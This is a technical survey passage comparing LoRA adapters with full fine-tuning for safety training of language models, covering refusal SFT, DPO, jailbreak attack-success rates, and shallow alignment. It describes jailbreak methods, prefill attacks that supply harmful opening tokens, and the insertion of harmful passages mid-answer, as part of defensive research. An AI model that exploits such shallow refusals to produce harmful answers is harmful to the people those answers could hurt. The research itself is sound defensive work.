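Thinking Machines also trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. The company had expected this because reinforcement learning gives a model very little information per answer.

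In these runs the model wrote 32 answers to each problem, a program checked them, and training made the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Each answer's contribution to the weight update is a direction multiplied by a score. The direction depends only on the model and the answer it wrote, so all the information about which answers earn reward is in the score. A score with N possible values carries at most log₂N bits, so a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit. SFT supplies roughly one bit per token, and an answer may have thousands of tokens.

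About 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, which is ample capacity for that much information. This doesn't prove that a rank-1 update can make the right change, since an adapter could have enough parameters but be limited to the wrong directions. For mathematics, the experiments provide good evidence that it can. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports successful training with far smaller updates. Adapters don't quite match full fine-tuning in every case, however. In *SRPO* (2026), a reasoning method that includes a distillation stage, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the full fine-tuning score on AIME.

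The argument should extend to RLHF, where a reward model gives each answer one score. Even if that score had 1,000 distinguishable levels, it would carry only about 10 bits. Li and colleagues cite a test on LLaMA-7B in which RLHF with LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning. The argument applies less cleanly to DPO. A preference label carries at most one bit, but other models often wrote the two answers, and the model being trained can also learn from the text of those answers.

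Models that earn equal reward can also differ in other ways. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) ran short reinforcement learning experiments on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The higher the adapter's rank, the further the trained model's probabilities drifted from the original's. Token depth measures this kind of drift, so a low-rank model could earn as much reward as a fully fine-tuned one and still look shallower.

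### Results with both rates tuned

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, show how much tuning can change the result of a comparison. They trained small models of 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They ran each method 15 times with different seeds, which fix the random choices in training. They first used preset learning rates, with LoRA's ten times as high as full fine-tuning's. In the main test, on an encoder (a model that reads text without writing any), full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%.

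The 90% confidence interval for that gap ran from 1.17 to 2.95 points. Alderete and colleagues had decided in advance to call the methods equivalent only if the whole interval was within 2 points of zero. The interval extended past 2 points, so the test was inconclusive. This standard is stricter than the common practice of treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that there is none.

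They then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of their preset rate, so the tenfold ratio was right but both rates were too high. The high rates had lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. LoRA may have lost so much more because its adapters had a multiplier of 16, compared with 2 for a rank-16 adapter with α = 32.

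With the selected learning rates and 15 new runs each, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The interval for the gap now ran from zero to 0.75 points in LoRA's favour, well within the margin, so the two methods were equivalent.

These models are classifiers that label prompts rather than answer them, so the result can't show whether LoRA teaches a chat model to refuse as reliably, or whether the refusals last. The equivalence test also covered only prompts from the same source as the training data. At the preset rates, the gap was about 2 points on those prompts but nearly 6 points on adversarial prompts from another source.

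O'Neill and colleagues used SFT to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine generative Qwen3 and Llama models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. Full fine-tuning had equal or lower validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on task scores, which they compared for models of up to 8 billion parameters. Both methods reduced general instruction-following ability by similar amounts.

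This is good evidence of parity for ordinary SFT. One weakness is that O'Neill and colleagues refined the training answers until they passed the same kind of evaluation that later produced the task scores. The study didn't include refusals or preference training.

### Three ways to match two models

Even after careful tuning, two models can differ in training loss, behaviour and how much training damaged their other abilities. To compare how fragile the models' alignment is, researchers have to decide which of these to hold equal.

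The numbers below are invented to show why the decision matters. Suppose someone teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, and saves the LoRA model at three points during training. They then train every saved model further on harmless data and count how many harmful requests each one still refuses.

| Invented model | Training loss | Refusals before | Drop in maths score | Refusals after |
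|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.50 | 90% | 4 points | 60% |
| LoRA, early | 0.50 | 80% | 2 points | 50% |
| LoRA, middle | 0.40 | 90% | 3 points | 60% |
| LoRA, late | 0.30 | 95% | 4 points | 70% |

The same two training runs can lead to three different conclusions, depending on how we match the models. Matching on training loss selects the early LoRA model, and LoRA looks more fragile. Matching on refusal rate selects the middle one, and the methods tie. Matching on damage to mathematical ability selects the late one, and LoRA looks more durable.

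Matching models on loss is easiest to do but hardest to interpret, because the loss covers every token of the example answers, including matters of style that have little to do with refusing. Loss can also change without a corresponding change in behaviour. When O'Neill and colleagues trained for eight passes through the data, validation loss got much worse after the second pass, while the task scores held steady or rose.

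To test whether alignment is shallow, it is usually best to compare models that show the behaviour at equal rates before further training. If one model refuses less to begin with, a lower rate after further training may only reflect its worse start. The models also have to refuse harmless requests at equal rates, and the test prompts have to be hard enough that neither model scores 100%, because two models that refuse every easy request could still differ a great deal.

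Comparing methods at equal damage to other abilities suits a developer who will accept only a certain amount of that damage. Without some such match, a method can look good just because it learned less. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small BERT model learned several tasks in turn. It forgot 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but its final average accuracy was higher with full fine-tuning, at 64.5% against 59.5%.

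### A checklist for comparisons

1. Objective: both methods should use the same objective and data. Parity in SFT or in reinforcement learning on mathematics is only indirect evidence about DPO.
2. Rank: the adapter should have enough parameters for the amount of data, and the report of the experiment should give α as well as the rank.
3. Adapted layers: the adapter should cover the feed-forward layers, not just attention.
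4. Learning rates: each method needs its own search, on data that the final test doesn't use. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, the search was too narrow.
5. Seeds: one run per method is not enough. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation in which single-run comparisons missed three out of four real improvements.
6. Matched behaviour: the models should refuse harmful and harmless requests at similar rates before anyone tests how deep or durable the refusals are.

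## Refusals and jailbreak resistance after each kind of safety training

Mou and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether LoRA weakens preference training. They trained the same chat models on the same safety data with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, using DPO in some runs and refusal SFT in others, and then tried to jailbreak them. The LoRA models were easier to jailbreak after DPO, but the two methods were much closer after refusal SFT, where LoRA also did far less damage to the models' other abilities.

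### The head-to-head test

The main models were the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which already refused many harmful requests. The safety data contained about 4,000 jailbreak prompts of 15 types, each with a safe answer from GPT-4 and an unsafe answer. Refusal SFT trained the models on the safe answers alone, while DPO used both the safe and unsafe answers.

Training on safety data alone can make a model worse at other tasks, so Mou and colleagues repeated the full fine-tuning runs with 12,000 ordinary examples mixed in. The LoRA runs, usually at rank 8, used only safety data.

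The table gives the results, in percentages, on two tests. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreak prompts from outside the training data, and a separate language model judged the answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Training | Attack success, DPO | MMLU, DPO | Attack success, refusal SFT | MMLU, refusal SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05 | 70.43 | 40.05 | 70.43 |
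| | Full, safety only | 15.95 | 69.98 | 0.05 | 67.22 |
| | Full, mixed data | 29.95 | 70.50 | 16.25 | 68.84 |
| | LoRA, safety only | 29.40 | 70.20 | 7.80 | 69.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30 | 54.48 | 18.30 | 54.48 |
| | Full, safety only | 6.45 | 11.83 | 0.05 | 9.34 |
| | Full, mixed data | 21.15 | 54.98 | 15.30 | 63.41 |
| | LoRA, safety only | 11.15 | 54.40 | 0.45 | 53.49 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70 | 56.81 | 56.70 | 56.81 |
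| | Full, safety only | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 6.25 |
| | Full, mixed data | 37.20 | 53.04 | 29.35 | 55.50 |
| | LoRA, safety only | 40.00 | 55.12 | 7.15 | 53.36 |

With DPO on safety data alone, full fine-tuning lowered attack success more than LoRA did on every model. But its near-perfect score on Mistral is not useful, because the model also became much less capable. MMLU fell to 0.16%, competition mathematics fell from 10.0% to 0.6%, and conversation quality fell from 6.55 to 2.04 out of ten. When Mou and colleagues read the answers of models trained only on safety data, they found that the models often refused harmless requests.

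Llama's results are harder to interpret because full DPO cut its MMLU score to 11.83%, well below chance, while its mathematics score stayed at 45.8% and its conversation rating barely changed. An MMLU answer counted as correct only if it began with the right letter, so a model that refused the question or wrote a sentence before choosing scored zero, even if it could have picked the right option. Some of Llama's lower attack success probably comes from indiscriminate refusal, but it is unclear how much because the results don't include a refusal rate for harmless prompts.

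The difference between full DPO and LoRA is easiest to interpret in Qwen, where the loss of general ability doesn't seem large enough to explain it. Full DPO left Qwen's MMLU score and conversation rating almost unchanged and lowered its mathematics score by about five points. It reduced attack success by 24 points, compared with 11 for LoRA. The gap was about as wide on two other sets of jailbreaks, where the fully fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 1.40% and 2.74% of the time and the LoRA model 15.11% and 15.80%.

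Full DPO also reduced jailbreaks more than LoRA did on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, but the gap was smaller. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 29.55% to 12.05% with full DPO and to 17.40% with LoRA. Full DPO also lowered the model's scores by 7 points on MMLU and 11 points on a programming test, while LoRA barely lowered either.

Mixing in ordinary data protected the fully fine-tuned models' abilities but gave up much of the safety gain. On WildJailbreak, LoRA then matched full fine-tuning on Qwen, beat it on Llama and trailed it by less than three points on Mistral. The fully fine-tuned Llama with mixed data was easier to jailbreak than before training. But on the other two jailbreak sets, full DPO with mixed data still beat LoRA on Qwen and Mistral. On Mistral, jailbreaks succeeded 5.84% and 8.96% of the time against full DPO, compared with 18.91% and 24.84% against LoRA.

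These comparisons are uneven because no LoRA run used mixed data, and ordinary examples might have weakened LoRA's safety gains too. The results do support the practical claim by Mou and colleagues that LoRA avoids the need to search for a good data mixture. That search is difficult in full fine-tuning. When they tried three sources of ordinary data for full refusal SFT, the source that produced the safest models also damaged other abilities the most. Increasing the ordinary data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples protected those abilities but reduced the safety gain.

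### Refusal SFT and DPO

The training objective mattered more for the adapters than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Switching Qwen's adapter from DPO to refusal SFT lowered attack success from 29.40% to 7.80%, which is lower than with full DPO fine-tuning. On Llama, the LoRA model trained with refusal SFT gave harmful answers to 0.45% of jailbreaks and lost about one point on MMLU.

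Refusal SFT with full fine-tuning on safety data alone nearly eliminated successful attacks, but it badly damaged Llama and Mistral and lowered Qwen's mathematics score by 11 points. With mixed data, full fine-tuning resisted jailbreaks less well than LoRA on all three jailbreak sets for all four models. So for refusal SFT, LoRA gave the better trade-off between safety and ability, even though full fine-tuning could reach a lower attack success rate.

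Mou and colleagues also simulated a developer who keeps discovering new jailbreaks. They divided the 15 attack types into three groups and added one group per round. After three rounds of refusal SFT with LoRA, attack success on WildJailbreak was 14.55% for Qwen and 1.50% for Llama. After three rounds of full DPO, it was 21.35% and 8.65%, and Llama had lost almost ten points on MMLU. The two setups differed in both objective and fine-tuning method, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. It does show that rounds of adapter training can build on one another when they all teach the same kind of behaviour. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' six-task experiment, where each round taught a different task, LoRA forgot the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning.

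An older study, *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, reached the opposite conclusion about the two objectives. It reports more than 300 adapter runs on four models with seven billion weights each, some with LoRA and some with QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights at lower precision. One comparison used QLoRA to train the instruction-tuned Mistral on harmlessness data. A classifier scored the model's answers to prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, with higher scores for less toxic answers. The score rose from 1.27 to 1.98 after SFT and to 3.52 after DPO.

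DPO worked much less well on models without instruction tuning. The same data and method lowered the pretrained Mistral's score from 1.26 to −3.70. Using LoRA instead of QLoRA gave 0.64, which is still lower than without DPO. SFT was therefore recommended before DPO.

The SFT adapters also covered only two attention matrices in each block, while the DPO adapters covered all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Thinking Machines found that LoRA performs worse when it leaves out the feed-forward layers, so some of DPO's advantage may come from better-placed adapters. Toxicity scores also measure something different from resistance to jailbreaks.

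The 300 runs show that DPO with an adapter can change harmful behaviour a lot, and that the result depends heavily on the data and the starting model. None of the runs used full fine-tuning, so they can't show whether adapters produce weaker alignment than full fine-tuning does. Their DPO learning rate was five times as high as the LoRA rate in Mou and colleagues' experiment. The weak LoRA results after DPO in that experiment may therefore reflect too little training rather than too low a rank.

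### Rank-1 adapters on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals, and later safety training tends to weaken its reasoning, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether adapters avoid this loss in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. These are Qwen and Llama models trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger model. They used SFT to train the models to refuse harmful requests, with example answers that each contained a one-line thought about not answering, followed by a refusal. They then measured how often the models gave safe answers to two sets of harmful requests, and how well the models did in mathematics, science and programming.

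Rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward layers made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and lowered reasoning scores much less. The scores stayed close to those of the original models, with small losses in some cases, such as programming for the 14-billion-parameter model.

The weight updates suggest that full fine-tuning changed far more than necessary. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It is 10 for an update with ten equally strong directions and near 1 for an update with one strong direction and many weak ones. For most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the full update had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. Random noise in matrices of that size would have a stable rank in the hundreds or thousands, so the updates had real structure, but it was spread over many more directions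 than the one that LoRA needed.

They then varied the adapter on the 14-billion model and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning that each version reached during training.

- Rank: rank 1 did best on AIME, the mathematics competition, and close to best on the science test.
- Matrices: each feed-forward part has three matrices. Adapting only the up-projection, one of the two that receive the layer's input, usually matched adapting all three and beat it on programming. Adapting only the down-projection, which produces the layer's output, was noticeably worse.
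- Layers: the model has 48 layers. Adapting layers 17 to 32 matched adapting all of them in mathematics and science and came slightly behind in programming. Layers 5 to 20 and layers 25 to 40 did worse.

Rank 1 may be enough because the model's original refusal behaviour survives reasoning training. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* reports that reasoning training masks a model's safety mechanisms without removing them, and that LoRA adapters on a few layers can restore them. Restoring an existing behaviour should take a much smaller update than teaching it from scratch. If this is right, a model that had not learned to refuse before its reasoning training might need a higher rank.

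Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks, which they considered a problem for other defences such as input filters. Their results show that a rank-1 adapter can teach a model to refuse plainly harmful requests, but not whether the model still refuses when someone disguises the request. Their results may also overstate the damage from full fine-tuning, because they used the same learning rate for both methods, and it was 50 times the rate Mou and colleagues used for full fine-tuning.

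Rank had only a slight effect in Mou and colleagues' refusal SFT runs, which included jailbreaks. Very high ranks gave somewhat weaker safety, and very low ranks did somewhat more damage to other abilities. They set α to 16 at every rank, so the multiplier α/r was 4 at rank 4 and 0.8 at rank 20, which makes the effects of rank and the multiplier hard to separate. The 14-billion-parameter model did best at rank 16.

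### Why adapters preserve other abilities

In refusal SFT, LoRA's smaller side effects are not explained by smaller weight changes. As noted earlier, LoRA made larger updates than full fine-tuning in most layers, yet it did less damage. Within full fine-tuning, mixing in ordinary data also made the updates larger, even though those models kept more of their abilities.

Mou and colleagues also ran 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts through each model before and after training, and measured how far the last token's activations moved at every layer. LoRA refusal SFT moved them less than full refusal SFT on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. A developer would want this pattern, but a larger shift on jailbreaks doesn't mean more refusals, since full refusal SFT blocked more attacks. DPO shifted the activations less than refusal SFT did, which fits its smaller updates and weaker jailbreak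 resistance.

To explain why LoRA's changes were so selective, Mou and colleagues measured the overlap between the update and the original weights:

1. Apply singular value decomposition to the original matrix W and to the update ΔW.
2. Take the eight strongest input directions (the v vectors) of each.
3. Compute the 64 cosines between the two sets of directions, and record the largest as the overlap for that matrix.
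4. Compare the five matrices with the highest overlap in each model.

The overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The argument is that an update preserves old abilities if it responds to different inputs. A rank-8 update responds only to the part of the input that lies along its eight input directions. If ordinary text produces activity along other directions, the adapter adds almost nothing to the output.

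This argument has a gap, because the measurement covers only the strongest eight of W's thousands of input directions. An update that does not overlap with those eight must still lie in the space of the others, and the model may use many of them. The strongest directions of W are also not necessarily those along which ordinary inputs lie.

Intruder dimensions are another reason to doubt that low overlap protects a model's abilities. By definition, an intruder has low overlap with every original singular vector, yet Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting. Low overlap therefore can't be enough, and the strength of the new direction and the inputs that activate it must also matter.

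LoRA's low overlap may also be weak evidence about safety. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The largest of 64 such cosines is usually around 0.04, and the largest in a whole model with about 200 matrices would be around 0.06, so values below 0.1 are not far above what chance would produce. An adapter's input directions come entirely from A, which starts random, so an adapter could have low overlap because A changed little during training.

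But A can move far from its random start. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) reports that the typical A matrix grew to 5.7 times its starting size during training on reasoning tasks. Mou and colleagues also found a difference between subjects that the random start can't explain. They trained Llama adapters on 4,000 examples of finance or code and compared them with the safety adapter, which had the lowest overlap and did the least damage to other abilities. Safety may be more separate from the model's other abilities, or learning to refuse may take less change, so that A stays closer to its random start.

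The overlap figures also exclude the adapter's output directions. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier work in which B, the matrix that sets the directions an adapter can write to, accounted for most of the adaptation. An adapter that responds to unusual inputs could still overwrite directions that later layers depend on.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured overlap on both sides in their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, using rank-4 adapters on the attention and feed-forward layers. LoRA's overlap was lower than full fine-tuning's in most of the model, but sometimes only slightly. They then tried to reduce the overlap further, which is a better test of whether it causes the damage. Adding a penalty for overlap to the training loss made no significant difference. Removing the overlapping part after training and scaling up the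 rest gave mixed results. The best version beat ordinary LoRA in mathematics and science, but did slightly better on one programming test and slightly worse on another.

So far, low overlap seems to accompany preserved abilities more than it explains them, since reducing overlap should have helped more consistently if it were the main cause of the damage. A stronger test would initialize A along W's strongest input directions and check whether that adapter damages the model as much as full fine-tuning does.

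### A theory based on spare rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer another explanation, based on rank. They analyse a simple model with one weight matrix, which has learned an old task and now learns a new one. The two tasks depend on input directions at right angles to each other. The new task's data also contains a little random noise along the old task's directions. This noise carries no information about the right answers, so the best solution for the new task ignores it. Full fine-tuning, run to completion, reaches that solution by setting the weights on those directions to zero, which erases the old task.

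A rank-r adapter can change only r directions. It uses them first for the new task, because that lowers the loss most, and uses any that are left to erase the strongest parts of the old task. Apart from a small term, the loss on the old task is then at most

C × (r − r_new) / d_old

where C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task completely, r_new is the rank that the new task needs, and d_old is the stable rank of the old task. Suppose the new task needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 4, so there are three spare directions. If d_old is 118.5, the loss on the old task is at most 2.5% of C. If d_old is 15.5, the limit is 19%. If d_old is 1.2, the formula gives no protection at all. In simulations with these three values of d_old, the range of ranks that worked for both tasks was wide for the largest, narrow for the middle one and empty for the smallest.

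According to this theory, LoRA should work well for adding a simple new behaviour, such as refusing, to a model with a complex old ability, such as reasoning, and less well when the old ability is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to refuse harmful requests. They measured its remaining ability with three tests of language understanding and found that LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and ability. They suggest that following instructions is simpler than reasoning, with a lower d_old, but they did not measure d_old in any real model.

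Mou and colleagues' results make it unlikely that LoRA generally fails on ordinary chat models. They tested four such models, and refusal SFT with LoRA left most of the models' abilities intact. Qwen's conversation rating fell from 7.65 to 7.64, and Llama's from 7.43 to 7.31. Mistral lost more, but much less than with full fine-tuning.

The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the conflict. The model on which LoRA failed had 1.5 billion weights, compared with 7 to 14 billion for the others, and was trained at five times the learning rate. The training data and ability tests also differed. Model size and learning rate seem more likely explanations than the lack of reasoning training, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The theory describes full fine-tuning that runs to completion, whereas real safety training usually stops after a few passes through the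 data.

### Refusals with several independent supports

The best evidence that adapters can produce jailbreak-resistant refusals comes from a more elaborate kind of supervised training. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, started from the finding that deleting a single direction from a chat model's internal activity can switch off its refusals. They wanted models that would still refuse if one such direction failed. Their method repeats these steps for ten rounds:

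1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Delete that direction, and all those from earlier rounds, while the model processes harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, and to keep its original token probabilities on harmless prompts, where nothing is deleted.

The training data had 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless prompts, with answers from the model itself. The tests used six types of jailbreak, three of which searched for prompts that worked against the specific model being tested. Those three are harder to resist than the fixed prompts in the WildJailbreak test. With full fine-tuning, the average attack success rate fell from 10.9% to 0.5% on Llama3-8B and from 47.5% to 4.6% on Gemma2-9B.

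Coalson and Hong then repeated the training of both models with rank-128 LoRA adapters on all the linear layers, at a higher learning rate than for full fine-tuning. Attack success, averaged over four of the six attack types, and general accuracy were both within about 0.6 percentage points of full fine-tuning. The LoRA models also answered more harmless requests, so more frequent refusal does not explain the attack results. Llama answered 97.2% of these requests with LoRA and 95.2% with full fine-tuning, and Gemma answered 94.4% and 86.1%.

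The 0.6-point gap provides limited reassurance because attacks of those four types rarely succeeded on the fully fine-tuned models. Their average success rates were about 0.6% for Llama and 1.4% for Gemma, so LoRA could have doubled Llama's rate and stayed within the gap. The comparison also left out the attack that worked best on the fully fine-tuned Gemma, which had a success rate of 21.5%. Still, the adapters clearly kept most of the protection. In two other models, which had no full fine-tuning run for comparison, LoRA reduced average attack success over all six types from 28.5% to 1.1% (Qwen2.5-14B) and from 46.0% to 1.9% (Granite-4.1-8B).

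This parity was for supervised training, with a rank much higher than the 8 that Mou and colleagues usually used. It doesn't show whether DPO with a larger or better-tuned adapter would also match full DPO. No single comparison has yet combined DPO, separately tuned learning rates and attacks that adapt to each trained model.

A model that resists altered prompts can still give a harmful answer when an attacker controls part of that answer. Coalson and Hong supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The fully fine-tuned Llama3-8B gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B, which they had trained with LoRA, did so at most 5.5% of the time, as did the two fully fine-tuned Gemma models. The difference therefore probably depends more on the starting model than on whether it was trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

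## How far into an answer the change reaches

A model that refuses reliably may have learned little more than how to begin its answers. In 2024, Qi and colleagues named this problem shallow safety alignment. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. It answered harmfully 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

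The pretrained model was therefore already able to continue a refusal once given its opening words. Safety training could get most of its effect by making those words likely, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

### Per-token KL divergence

Qi and colleagues measure token depth by the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. At position t of a prewritten harmful answer, it is

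D(t) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the trained model's probability that the next token is v, given the prompt and the answer so far, and q(v) is the original model's probability. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly.

Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position, one that refuses and one that continues a harmful answer. The numbers below are invented. The second row assumes the first token was the harmful one.

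| Position | Chance of refusing, original | Chance of refusing, trained | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 1.99 |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 0.008 |

For position 1, the sum is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.90) = 1.99. The chance of a fully harmful two-token answer falls from 88% to 4.8%, so the trained model looks safe in an ordinary test. But if the first token is harmful, the trained model continues the harmful answer 96% of the time, almost as often as the original model does. A harmful opening can appear because a user supplies it, a jailbreak makes it likely, or random sampling picks it.

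DPO's loss does not penalise this kind of shallowness, because it depends only on the log-probability of the whole answer. In the example, that log-probability falls by 2.91, of which the first token accounts for 2.89. The loss would be the same if the second token had accounted for most of the fall.

KL divergence also captures differences unrelated to safety. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of about 1.8 early in Llama-3.1-8B's answers and about 0.5 later. The tokens the base model still favoured were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The late divergence of 0.5 may therefore reflect a change in writing style more than any ability to stop a harmful answer.

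### Why the training signal fades

Part of the explanation is in the training data. Qi and colleagues point out that people writing example answers for SFT would not naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, the model writes its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that the reward model could penalise.

Lyu, Jia and colleagues offer a more general explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Autoregressive consistency is a model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began. After "I cannot fulfil your", the next word is almost certainly "request", which the pretrained model already predicts.

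Training has little effect where the model already gives the correct token a high probability. A model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In SFT, the push on the correct token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9. If a later word has a probability of 0.98, the push is 0.02, which is one forty-fifth as large.

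Lyu and colleagues turn this into a bound. If the model gives the next token a probability of at least 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is smaller than

C × √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. They then show that a small training step leaves the late predictions nearly certain, so the next step also has little effect on them. The same reasoning covers DPO, whose gradient combines the token-by-token gradients of the preferred and rejected answers.

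The bound is much weaker for real models than for the idealised ones in the proof. When Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound equals C, which gives no reduction. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a softer version of the assumption, so the theory explains why the signal should weaken but not why it should almost disappear.

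The argument could also fail for DPO if training goes on long enough. The DPO gradient that lowers a rejected token's probability also contains the factor 1 − p, so it starts small when the token is nearly certain. But as training makes the token less likely, the factor grows, whereas in SFT it keeps shrinking. The proof avoids this problem by limiting how far the weights move in total.

Preference data may itself limit how far into an answer DPO's changes reach. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the features that distinguish preferred answers often appear in the early tokens.

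*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about RLHF with a different argument. When a model is trained to reduce harm, a token position contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there changes how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. Suppose answers that open with a refusal are never harmful, while those that open by agreeing are harmful 90% of the time. The first token then has a large effect on the likely harm. If the figure stays at 90% whatever the second token is, the second position contributes nothing to the gradient.

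A position's contribution to the training signal is the covariance between the expected harm after the model chooses the token there and the gradient of that token's log-probability. Once the harm is settled, the expected harm is constant, so the covariance is zero and later positions contribute no signal. Young calls the point where the harm is settled the harm horizon.

Real answers rarely have such a sharp horizon, since a model can start to comply and then stop. For these answers, Young proves only that a token's gradient has an upper limit proportional to the square root of the variance in harm that the token explains. A token that explains 1% as much variance as the first could still have a limit one-tenth as high. Standard objectives do favour early tokens, but the claim that they cannot produce deep alignment is too strong for most real answers.

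### Why rank does not enter the argument

Neither explanation depends on the rank of the weight update. In Lyu and colleagues' bound, the factor √(2ε) depends only on how confident the model is. Switching to LoRA, which means taking gradients with respect to A and B instead of W, changes C but not this factor. In Young's argument, a constant expected harm has zero covariance with the gradient, whether that gradient is for an adapter or a full matrix. Both explanations therefore predict shallow alignment from full fine-tuning as well as from LoRA.

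They don't show that the two methods would be equally shallow. The same weights process every position, so training that targets the first few tokens also shifts later predictions. Young calls these shifts incidental and shows that, beyond the harm horizon, they are uncorrelated with harm. A model could therefore have a clear KL divergence from the base model at token 100 and still be no more likely than the base model to stop a harmful answer there.

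Rank might affect the size of these incidental shifts. An adapter that responds to features present throughout the answer would change every position, while one that responds mainly to the end of the prompt would change the opening most. Rottman and colleagues saw more drift at higher ranks, so a fully fine-tuned model might show more divergence late in the answer than a LoRA model without being any safer.

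### Training that reaches later tokens

If the data and the objective cause shallow alignment, changing them should make alignment deeper. Qi and colleagues tested this with recovery examples, in which a harmful answer starts and then switches to a refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful instructions, mixed with ordinary ones to keep the model useful. The refusal came straight after the instruction half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer the other half.

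The KL divergence from the base model increased at token positions well past the start of the answer. When the answer began with five harmful tokens already supplied, the share of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with forty it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's general helpfulness score dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Recovery examples work less well when the harmful text appears partway through a refusal. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained models to recover at many positions. For each example, they tried inserting a harmful passage at 32 places in a refusal, picked the place where the model was most likely to continue harmfully, and trained it to refuse from there. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, attacks that inserted 50-token harmful passages at random positions succeeded 3.4% of the time after this training, compared with 22.3% after training on recovery examples and 80.4%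 after ordinary refusal SFT.

These rates may make the training look more effective than it was, because an attack counted as a failure if any refusal phrase from a list appeared in the next 50 tokens. The training taught the model to produce such phrases, and the model could write one and then return to the harmful answer.

Bach and colleagues changed the training objective instead. Their method finds the 100 tokens that the base model favours most relative to the aligned model, and penalises large logits for those tokens in harmful contexts. It also trains the model to imitate a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates the effect of the original safety training. When attacks forced the answer to begin harmfully, their success rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

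Young proposes rewarding the model for producing words such as "Sorry" at any point in a harmful answer. In the simplest version, the reward adds a constant to the log-odds of such a word. If the base model's chance of producing one is 1%, adding 4.6 raises it to about 50%. The proposal is theoretical, and Young warns that changing the model's predictions at so many positions could make it less fluent or knowledgeable.

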